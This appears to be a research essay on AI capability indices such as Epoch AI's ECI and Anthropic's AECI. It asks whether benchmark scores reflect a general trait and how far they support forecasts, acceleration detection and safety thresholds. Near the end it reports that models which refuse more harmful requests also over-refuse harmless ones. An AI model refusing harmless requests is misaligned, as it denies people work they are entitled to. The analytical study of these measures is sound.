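| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
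| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics rose in one model and fell in the other. Qwen gained an average of 12 points in mathematics and 3.4 points elsewhere, but only 0.5 points elsewhere if CoQA is excluded. CoQA scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, so Qwen may mostly have learned to answer in a tidier form. Gemma is harder to interpret because it gained only about two points in mathematics, which left little improvement to transfer.

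The gains also don't match the benchmarks' loadings. GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME exam have almost equal loadings on Epoch AI's first component, so a rise in general capability should move them by about the same number of standard deviations. Qwen gained 18.8 points on AIME 2024 and 4.9 on GPQA. Those gains would be equal in standard deviations only if AIME scores varied nearly four times as much between models as GPQA scores do.

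Cheng and colleagues propose that training changes which strategy a model picks. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{correct}\mid z)$$

where z runs over the valid strategies for the problem. The probabilities of all strategies, valid or not, add up to one, so favouring some of them means neglecting others. Tasks that need the favoured strategies improve and tasks that need the neglected ones get worse. On 240 questions, the number of distinct strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. This resembles Thomson's pool of elements, except that Thomson's elements don't compete.

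A pure rise in ability should also increase the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. After training, Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 more than doubled with one attempt per problem, but with 1,024 attempts the rate fell from 90% to 83%, or by two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a reasoning task Qwen had rarely solved before, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. So the training expanded the range of problems the model could solve in some areas, but not in all.

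*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points outside them. Across the 18 models, the correlation between gains inside and outside the training domains was only 0.08. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, but even the top of that range is below the typical correlation between two benchmarks. Results varied widely, even between two coding models that the same developers had trained by the same method. Both gained at least 25 points in coding, but elsewhere the 7-billion-parameter model lost 23 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24.

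Because published models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, coding or knowledge-based reasoning). None of the three improved significantly outside its own domain. The mathematics version gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it improved at coding. A Llama model given the same mathematics training, however, gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant. The paper describes all its variants as failing to generalise, which is too strong a claim given the Llama result.

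Other experiments found more transfer, especially into mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on those subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also reports that training in other domains improved scores in mathematics, coding and science but did little for logic, simulation and questions about tables. Its explanation is that models have already learned a great deal of mathematics, coding and science from their original training text, and reinforcement learning in any domain helps them use it. Scores in those subjects rose more on the easier benchmarks than on the harder ones.

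Geometry training gave one of the clearer positive results. In *Milestones over Outcome* (2026), two small vision-language models trained only on geometry problems improved on a general reasoning test, one from 12.5 to 19.5 and the other from 16.5 to 20.0. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) may reconcile such results with the failures. It finds that training on artificial puzzles can improve a model's general approach to mathematics problems, but that the model still needs practice in mathematics to carry out the steps.

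Training a model by imitation can make its benchmark scores diverge even more than training it with rewards. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen to copy worked mathematics solutions, its AIME 2024 score rose from 14 to 63, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29 to 19 and its IFEval score from 66 to 22. Some other scores fell to zero, which suggests that the model stopped giving answers in a format that could be scored. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that imitation harms skills outside mathematics more than reinforcement learning does, though reinforcement learning improves them little.

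The experiments are evidence against a single ability that any successful training must raise. Transfer occurs but is uneven, which fits overlapping elements or mutual help better. An important limit is that all the experiments start from a model that has finished its original training on text. That earlier stage may well improve nearly everything at once, and most of the positive manifold could come from it. If so, the general factor should weaken as developers rely more on specialised reinforcement learning.

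### Does a benchmark mean the same thing for every developer?

Measurement invariance offers a test that doesn't require training anything. For developer g, write the score on benchmark i as

$$x_{i}=\nu_{ig}+\lambda_{ig}f+e_i$$

where ν is the expected score of a model with average capability. Invariance requires ν and λ to be the same for every developer. If the loadings λ differ, a rise in capability has a different effect on the score depending on who made the model. If only ν differs, the benchmark is easier for one developer's models than for equally capable models from another.

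A developer that trains heavily on tasks resembling a benchmark could easily raise its models' index values without changing their capability. If an index weights four benchmarks equally and such training makes one of them 10 ECI points easier for the developer's models, their index values rise by about 2.5 points, more than the gap that separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.1. The ECI's errors for Claude and Gemini models already point to differences of this kind.

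An index can be biased even if it predicts real-world performance equally well for two developers. *g, a Statistical Myth* makes this point about groups of people, citing the psychometrician Roger Millsap. Scores contain error, so if a model from a strong developer and one from a weak developer have the same score, the first model's score is probably too low and the second's too high. The first will tend to do better in practice. An unbiased index should therefore slightly underpredict the performance of the strong developer's models, and an index that predicts equally well for both developers may be biased.

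Invariance over time is just as important for an index that tracks progress. Krakauer recalculated the first component as each new model joined a battery of four benchmarks, and the weights always stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. This is limited evidence of stability, because the squared weights add up to one, so four benchmarks with high and similar correlations will always have weights near 0.5. Each recalculation also reused all the earlier models. Finally, the weights do not show whether a benchmark has become easier for models of a given capability, as it would if they were trained on similar tasks.

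### Does general ability come at the expense of special skills?

Krakauer draws a bolder conclusion from the same data, which cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks but include fewer than half of the possible scores. He argues that a strong general factor hides a growing set of trade-offs, in which models gain one specialised ability but lose some of another. His main evidence is that after he subtracts the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and their average is −0.24.

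Subtraction would produce that average almost regardless of the data. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so after the first component is gone, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. A sum that never varies has a variance of zero. If the K remainders have equal variances, this means that

$$K+K(K-1)\,\bar r=0,\qquad \bar r=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five benchmarks, the average correlation between the remainders must be −0.25. A model with an unusually high remainder on one benchmark must have lower remainders on the others, even if it excels at all of them.

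Krakauer's own correction for release date is more informative. GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80 after the subtraction but at +0.47 when he removes only the time trend. Models that were good at arithmetic for their date also tended to be good at science. Skills may still fall into real groups, since after the correction arithmetic correlates with coding at 0.90, and competition mathematics with science at 0.86. But models could still improve in all of these groups. The data also come from only 19 models.

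The claimed decline of the general factor is also doubtful. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer says the time trend can't explain the drop because a six-month period contains almost no trend, but the first period lasted thirteen months, so its share includes more of the trend. Each period also has only seven models.

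He also suggests that models have begun to use tools for routine procedures. His evidence is that the first component shifted by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. Removing that one model shifts it by 5.6 degrees, so the result depends heavily on a single case. The benchmarks were designed to test models without tools, so they are poor evidence about tool use. AI models may be becoming more specialised, but these data can't establish it.

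### Benchmarks that nobody trained for

Epoch AI proposes a simpler way to choose between its two worlds, by testing models on an unusual task that none of them has practised and checking whether the scores follow general capability. If models share a single transferable ability, the scores should still show the correlations that the loadings predict. In the contingent world, the correlations should be close to zero. Under Thomson's model, they should fall in between, because an unfamiliar task may still use many familiar elements.

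It is hard to know which tests are unfamiliar to a model, since developers rarely disclose their training data. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the leading models do badly attract more attention. Too few models have taken the picture version of Raven's matrices, which had looked like a promising case.

A new benchmark would be more informative if evaluators kept it private and tested models released within a few months of one another, so that general progress over time couldn't create the correlation. They could then publish it and repeat the analysis on the next generation of models. If scores began to follow the index only after developers knew about the benchmark, that would be good evidence that developers were training for each skill separately.

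## When can an index be used to forecast capability trends?

Forecasters can use an index without knowing why benchmark scores rise together. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer could use a block test without a theory of what it measured, as long as new applicants resembled the old ones. Forecasting AI progress is harder because next year's models will differ from this year's, and developers may train them in new ways. How much these differences matter depends on what is being forecast.

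| Target | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The index itself | The highest ECI at the end of 2027 | A stable battery, or sound links between old and new benchmarks |
| A benchmark outside the index | The best score on next year's new coding test | A stable relation between the index and that benchmark as well |
| Real-world ability | Whether a model can finish a month-long software project | A stable relation between the index and success at that work as well |

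Claims about the speed of progress need a further assumption, that a point on the index means the same at every level.

### How forecasts of the ECI have fared

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line to the models that set a new capability record on release. The slope is 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), close to the 0.56-unit gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Repeating the fit on 100 random selections of benchmarks gave a median slope of 0.54, with 95% of the slopes between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, although all the selections came from one collection and share its biases.

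Extending the line gave a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The published ECI uses different units, but two models' scores are enough to convert between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 in the paper and 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. On the ECI scale, the 2028 forecast is about 192 and the slope is 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16.

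The first year has gone fairly well for this forecast. The table extends the paper's slope from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

| Record-setting model | Date | Forecast (range from the slope's interval) | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 (159–163) | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164 (162–168) | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 167 (164–170) | 174 |

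Part of the November miss comes from Epoch AI's switch to its Bayesian fit that month, which changed models' values. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166, while Epoch AI's November figure for it was 169. If the switch also added three points to Fable 5.2, its value on the older scale would be about 171, just above the forecast range. Epoch AI warns that a model's value can also shift slightly when results for other models come in, even if the method stays the same. Anyone betting on a future ECI should therefore specify which version of the index will settle the bet.

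Epoch AI published a trend estimate using data from 1 September 2026. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. The trend line predicts 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 falls inside the interval on either version of the scale. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the line and the scatter of models around it, but assumes the straight line continues.

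A trend line doesn't identify what would bend it. The Rosetta Stone paper makes a start on this by separating training compute from better algorithms. It uses three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and fits

$$C = k\log F + b$$

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k is 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units, or 3 ECI points. Among record-setting models, b rose by about 0.3 a year. If developers stopped increasing compute, then, the paper's slope would fall from 0.55 to about 0.3. That figure is very rough, since the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, but it gives a forecaster some idea of what to expect if spending on compute slows down.

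### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Suppose a capability index stands at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years. As explained earlier, the ECI's formula fits benchmark scores equally well if every capability C is replaced by its exponential, so the data support both rows below equally.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e^C | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 | 54.6 |

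Progress is steady on the first scale, but on the second the yearly gain grows from 4.7 to 12.7 to 34.5. Taking the logarithm of C instead would make progress appear to slow down. The benchmark scores are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether progress is accelerating.

The scale also affects a careless forecast. Someone who expects the last gain on the second scale to repeat will predict 54.6 + 34.5 = 89.1 for year 5, which is 4.5 on the first scale. Someone who does the same on the first scale will predict 5. The two would agree if the forecaster using the second scale had fitted an exponential curve. They disagree about which pattern will continue, which they can check in year 5.

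Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, thinks this problem undermines most talk of how fast AI is improving. To call one release a big leap and another a small step, we need a scale like Celsius, on which each additional degree is the same amount of heat. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The ECI gets its distances from the logistic curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% are equal steps on every benchmark. Lewis points out that if each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would fix only the order of the models.

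One of Lewis's examples is the gap between successive GPT models. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, though GPT-5 impressed many people less. The paper suggests that releases in between made GPT-5 less of a surprise, or that the early data were too sparse. Lewis's explanation is that the estimated distances never corresponded to anything real, and the benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right.

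But many forecasts don't need real distances. For example, changing the scale doesn't change the predicted date when a model will first score 80% on some benchmark, as long as the forecaster converts the trend along with the models and the target. Lewis himself finds that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so the overall results don't depend much on the choice of curve.

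A sudden change of pace also survives a change of scale. If f is any smooth increasing transformation, the speed on the new scale is

$$\frac{d f(C)}{dt}=f'(C)\,\frac{dC}{dt}$$

C is almost the same just before and just after a break, so f′(C) is too. A sudden doubling of speed therefore remains a doubling on every smooth scale. A gradual acceleration may not remain an acceleration on another scale, because f′(C) can change along with it. To attribute a sharp break to measurement, one must therefore find something in the measurement that changed abruptly at the same time.

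### Human time as a yardstick

One reply to Lewis is to tie the index to something with familiar units. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people on software tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The Rosetta Stone researchers fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of this horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the rest. In minutes, the result is

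$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69C-4.58}$$

Predictions from the combined benchmarks had an R² of 0.85. Predictions from a single benchmark were usually worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified was actively misleading, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Combining benchmarks clearly helped, but the researchers chose the test models at random rather than by date. Most of the test models probably resembled models used in the fit, so they were easier to predict than a new generation would be.

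By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its rule of thumb was about five points per doubling. At 14 points a year, that means roughly three doublings a year. Epoch AI gives two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ECIs of 150.0 and 155.0, which implies one doubling by that rule. According to Lewis, METR's horizon estimates for the two are 293 and 719 minutes, or 1.3 doublings.

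The paper used the link to translate its 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Over three years, the uncertainty in the slope alone would produce a factor of

$$e^{\,3.69\times 3\times(0.67-0.45)}\approx 11.4$$

So the interval appears to leave out any doubt about the link between capability and time, or about whether the trend will last.

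Lewis argues that using human time as the unit of capability leads to absurd comparisons. In minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (426) is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5 (293). He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, which would make doublings a better unit than minutes. This is plausible, but it is another assumption about the scale. The time horizon does give a forecast a concrete meaning, since someone can test a claim such as "a model will complete half of the tasks that take a person a week."

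Time horizons also depend on who was timed. On tasks taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it recruited. If everyone timed had been ten times faster, every horizon would have shrunk by the same factor and the doubling time wouldn't have changed. But the trend would be distorted if faster people happened to do the longer tasks.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead used human performance as its reference point, placing four groups of people on the Rosetta Stone scale. Average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. By extending the trend among leading models, the lab forecast that AI would reach the top performers' level in October 2027, with an interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

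These labels are less reliable than the dates suggest. The level for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one by a leading player of a picture-location game and one by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The group also left out eight of the 38 benchmarks because people and AI models find different things hard. With all the benchmarks included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The forecast is a reasonable estimate of when AI will pass a certain point on a scale of technical benchmarks, but the label for that point adds little information.

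### Detecting an acceleration

Some researchers expect progress to speed up sharply if AI systems take over AI research. Epoch AI suggests that a capability index could give an early warning of this. The Rosetta Stone paper tested the idea on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to rise faster while benchmark difficulty rose steadily. The detection method fits a trend line with a bend at the best-fitting point, and flags an acceleration if the slope after the bend is large enough compared with the slope before it.

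With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect, but raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The false alarms are a serious weakness. In simulations with no acceleration at all, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose that a real doubling has a one-in-ten chance of happening in some period and that the method never misses one. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

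$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times0.38}\approx 23\%$$

An alarm would more than double the probability of an acceleration, but most alarms would still be false. The researchers therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence. The true error rate may be higher, since the simulations didn't include changes in what the benchmarks test.

On real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2, so the alarm would not have gone off. Later analyses by Epoch AI found a similar change:

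| Analysis | Earlier or slower trend | Later or faster trend | Where the data are split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone paper | 8 points a year | 16 points a year | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, with data from December 2021 | 8 | 15 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 | 14 | Non-reasoning and reasoning models |

The April date is odd because the first reasoning models came out five months later. They probably brought an immediate jump in scores as well as a faster trend. In September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts almost five points above its line for other models. A line that bends but has no gap can't show a jump, so it has to steepen before the jump happens.

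Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves forecast capability trends, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and tested it on what came next, mainly over the following six months, then repeated the process as more data came in. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain, and curves that agree over six months can differ widely after three years.

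Estimates of how much a trend has accelerated also depend on the date chosen for the supposed break. In Anthropic's version of the index, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranges from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on which model marks the break, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

### When the battery changes

Lewis offers a different explanation for the 2024 break. Around the time reasoning models appeared, evaluators released many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models excel. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate models more sharply. METR's tasks may have the same problem, because they combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend in scores bends near where the two sets meet. If so, the acceleration in the ECI doesn't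 confirm the acceleration in the time horizon, because changes in the tests could explain both.

If maths and coding scores improve by 15 index points a year and all other scores improve by 3, an index with a quarter of its weight on maths and coding will rise by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to three-quarters, the index will rise by 12 points a year, double the previous rate, although no skill is improving any faster. But this example assumes a large change in the battery and that maths and coding were already improving five times as fast as other skills.

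The maths index also accelerated, which is evidence against the simplest version of Lewis's argument, because a shift towards maths can't explain an acceleration among maths benchmarks. Lewis replies that the oldest benchmark in the index separates models less sharply than the newer ones do. The statistical model corrects for that if every question follows the same S-shaped curve, but may not correct for it fully if the curves differ.

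Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, supports Lewis better. It is a single set of machine-learning tasks, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive, since it would look the same if AI really had accelerated while benchmarks happened to improve. The cleanest test would recalculate the trend using only benchmarks that many models took both before and after the break, but few benchmarks stay useful for that long.

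To link old and new benchmarks soundly, at least a few models must have taken both, and those models must stand in the same relation to each other on both. The second condition is unlikely to hold, because test makers often choose new benchmarks that current models fail. Suppose a quarter of the battery consists of benchmarks chosen because the leading model scored 7 points below its general level on them. The next model is 2 points better in general and doesn't share these weaknesses. It will gain 2 points on most of the battery and 9 on the chosen benchmarks, so an average will rise by 3.75 points instead of 2. The index would always rise too quickly if test makers always chose benchmarks this way, and it would appear to accelerate if they began to do so more often.

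Training for the tests could have a similar effect. Rosetta Stone compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their announcements with ones they don't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random groupings of benchmarks often produce differences at least that large. This is mildly reassuring, although developers could also be training on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks they don't report.

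### Predicting other tasks without a trait

The 2024 study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto made forecasts of a different kind, which they called observational scaling laws. Researchers had usually studied the effect of scale by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. Ruan and his colleagues used the published scores of existing models instead. They reduced a table of standard benchmark scores to a few principal components, and then fitted a curve from the components to performance on some other task:

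$$\text{score on the new task}=\sigma(\beta_1 S_1+\beta_2 S_2+\dots+\alpha)$$

Here S₁, S₂ and so on are a model's values on the components, and the other numbers come from fitting the curve to weaker models. Putting a stronger model's values into the curve then gives a prediction for the new task. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster must also predict its component values. Within a family of models, these rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but each family has its own line because some developers get more out of the same compute. The study reported that simpler benchmarks could predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

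The method requires only that the relation between the old scores and the new task hold for stronger models as well as weaker ones. The components don't have to be real abilities. Thurstone's problem of where to draw the axes doesn't arise, because rotating the components and adjusting the β's to match leaves every prediction unchanged. Factor indeterminacy isn't a problem either, since the components are calculated directly from the scores.

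Kearns, using principal components, and Zhu, using a plain average, both found that models' scores on other tasks predict their scores on a held-out task far better than facts such as model size do. Both tests used existing models and benchmarks, so they don't show that this relation will hold after developers change how they train models.

Performance on real work is harder to forecast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest ECIs and are roughly tied, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and Astra 65%. The index correctly identified two leading models but did not predict the gap between them.

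Economic effects are even further removed from the index. Lewis notes that METR's time horizons grew from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, while the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Whether AI tools help depends on both what the models can do and how people use them.

### What a real trait would add

A weighted average can forecast well for a year or two if the set of benchmarks stays balanced, developers keep working towards similar goals, and the target resembles the benchmark tasks. The best evidence that these conditions hold is a record of forecasts made before the results came in and tested on models newer than any used to make the forecasts. The ECI now has about a year of such evidence for its own trend, but much less for performance on real work.

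Even if an index measures a real trait, a forecast based on it can miss a change in trend, as happened when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches an ECI of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Better measurement of the models that existed in early 2024 wouldn't have closed that gap, because a forecaster would have needed to foresee the new training method.

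A latent trait would also help in forecasting performance on a new task from the index. If one ability causes all the scores, a training method that raises it should raise each benchmark score by the amount that the benchmark's loading implies. The index's trend over time would change, but its relation to other tasks would hold. If the index is an average of separate skills, that relation could change too, because a new method might improve some skills and not others. The distinction also matters when test makers add benchmarks that current models fail. If the trait is stable and the new tests are soundly linked to the old ones, they would measure the same ability at a higher level, whereas an average could gradually come to measure something else.

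The 2024 break is a rough test of this. If reasoning models had gained mainly in one general ability, progress on WeirdML should have sped up along with the ECI. It didn't, although one year of data from before the break is too little to be sure. Epoch AI notes that the measures that accelerated are concentrated in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones in training. A forecaster who uses the ECI's faster trend to predict progress in work without checkable answers assumes that those gains carry over.

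## When can an index be used to set risk thresholds?

AI developers' safety policies set thresholds at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or closer testing. A threshold could be a level of a capability index above which the company assumes a model probably has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. It could also be a faster rise in the index, taken as a sign that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. A threshold needs to be more reliable than a forecast, because it has to be right about each model it lets through and not just on average.

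### Equal indices, unequal hazards

An average lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Suppose an index is the equally weighted average of standardized scores in mathematics, coding, science and cybersecurity. Model A is average in all four. Model B is 1.5 standard deviations above average in cybersecurity and 0.5 below average in each of the others. Both have an index of 0, so no threshold on the index can separate them, even though B is much more capable in cybersecurity.

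Even a test from the right field can be a poor guide to a specific danger. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic compared three models on cyber tests with their safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: points out of 16 for building attacks | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9.6 |
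| Firefox: full working attacks | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4 on CyberGym and 8 on the Firefox test. If the same relation held for Mythos Preview, its CyberGym score alone would predict that it builds a working Firefox attack 38% of the time, but the actual figure was 71%. The prediction is rough, since Opus 4.7's 1.2% success rate on the Firefox test reflects only three successes in 250 trials, but CyberGym is much closer to the hazard than a general index is.

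An index also leaves out safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of one model with the same weights. Their scores are broadly comparable wherever Fable 5's safety filters don't intervene, so a general index would give them about the same value. But when the filters detect cyber work, they route it to Opus 4.8, and safeguards cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0%. The danger to the public depends on what users can get a model to do, which can differ greatly between two products with the same index value.

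### An 8% chance above the line

A high correlation between the index and the hazard doesn't remove the problem. Let I be a model's index and H its level of some dangerous ability, both standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of r. Among models with index i, the hazard has a mean of ri and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so

$$P(H>h\mid I=i)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{h-ri}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

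where Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose that r is 0.9, that the ability becomes dangerous at 1.5, and that a model has an index of 1. Its expected hazard is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the danger line is 1.38 standard deviations above what we expect. The chance that the model is over the line is about 8%. Among ten such models with independent strengths and weaknesses, the chance that at least one is over it is nearly 60%.

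A correlation of 0.9 is also optimistic. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between benchmarks from different categories is only 0.68, and it is probably lower among models of one generation. The formula also assumes that models differ from their expected hazard by chance, but a developer that trains heavily on security tasks will produce models that are more hazardous than expected.

### Do safety and hazard scores follow general capability?

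A threshold on the index would work best for a hazard that rises with general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. The paper warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Desai and colleagues extended the question to 39 safety benchmarks covering seven concepts. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Models with higher capability scores tended to score lower on the privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks.

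They also asked whether two benchmarks need separate traits. For each pair, they fitted one shared trait and then one trait per benchmark, and measured how often each version gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance than an incorrect one. The gain from separate traits shows how different the two benchmarks are:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks | 0.012 |
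| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour (reversed) and capability | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, an ethics benchmark is as close to a capability benchmark as two capability benchmarks are to each other. Two refusal benchmarks are less close than that. Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) are furthest apart, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

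In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77% and fitted well, with a CFI of 0.97. However, a three-factor model places only seven restrictions on the correlations among eight benchmarks, which makes a good fit easier to get. The researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness.

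If two traits are uncorrelated, the squares of an index's correlations with them can't add up to more than 1. For example, if refusal strictness and truthfulness are uncorrelated, an index that correlates at 0.9 with refusal strictness can correlate at no more than √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 with truthfulness. So although some kinds of unsafe behaviour correlate closely with capability, no single index can correlate closely with all of them.

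Most of these benchmarks test how a model behaves, but a policy on dangerous abilities depends on what the model could do. The evidence on abilities is thinner and comes mostly from developers. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reached a different verdict in each field, and one index value couldn't have produced them all. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The model was far better than Opus 4.8 at building cyber attacks, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated it well below the company's own engineers at AI research.

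### The slope of Anthropic's own index

Anthropic has used an index to help detect whether AI is accelerating AI research. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to help judge whether AI has reached that threshold. The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and tests link the public scores to the internal ones.

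Anthropic uses only those of its own models that set a new record. It fits two straight lines to their AECI values over time, one before and one after a chosen breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that progress has doubled in speed. The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. The slope went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

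The earlier slopes are almost the same, so the disagreement comes from the later ones. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and a slope over such a short period depends heavily on dates. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the steepest slope would have been about a third lower. Counting only records causes another problem, because a company that set no new record for a year would add no points to the graph, and the ratio would stay the same.

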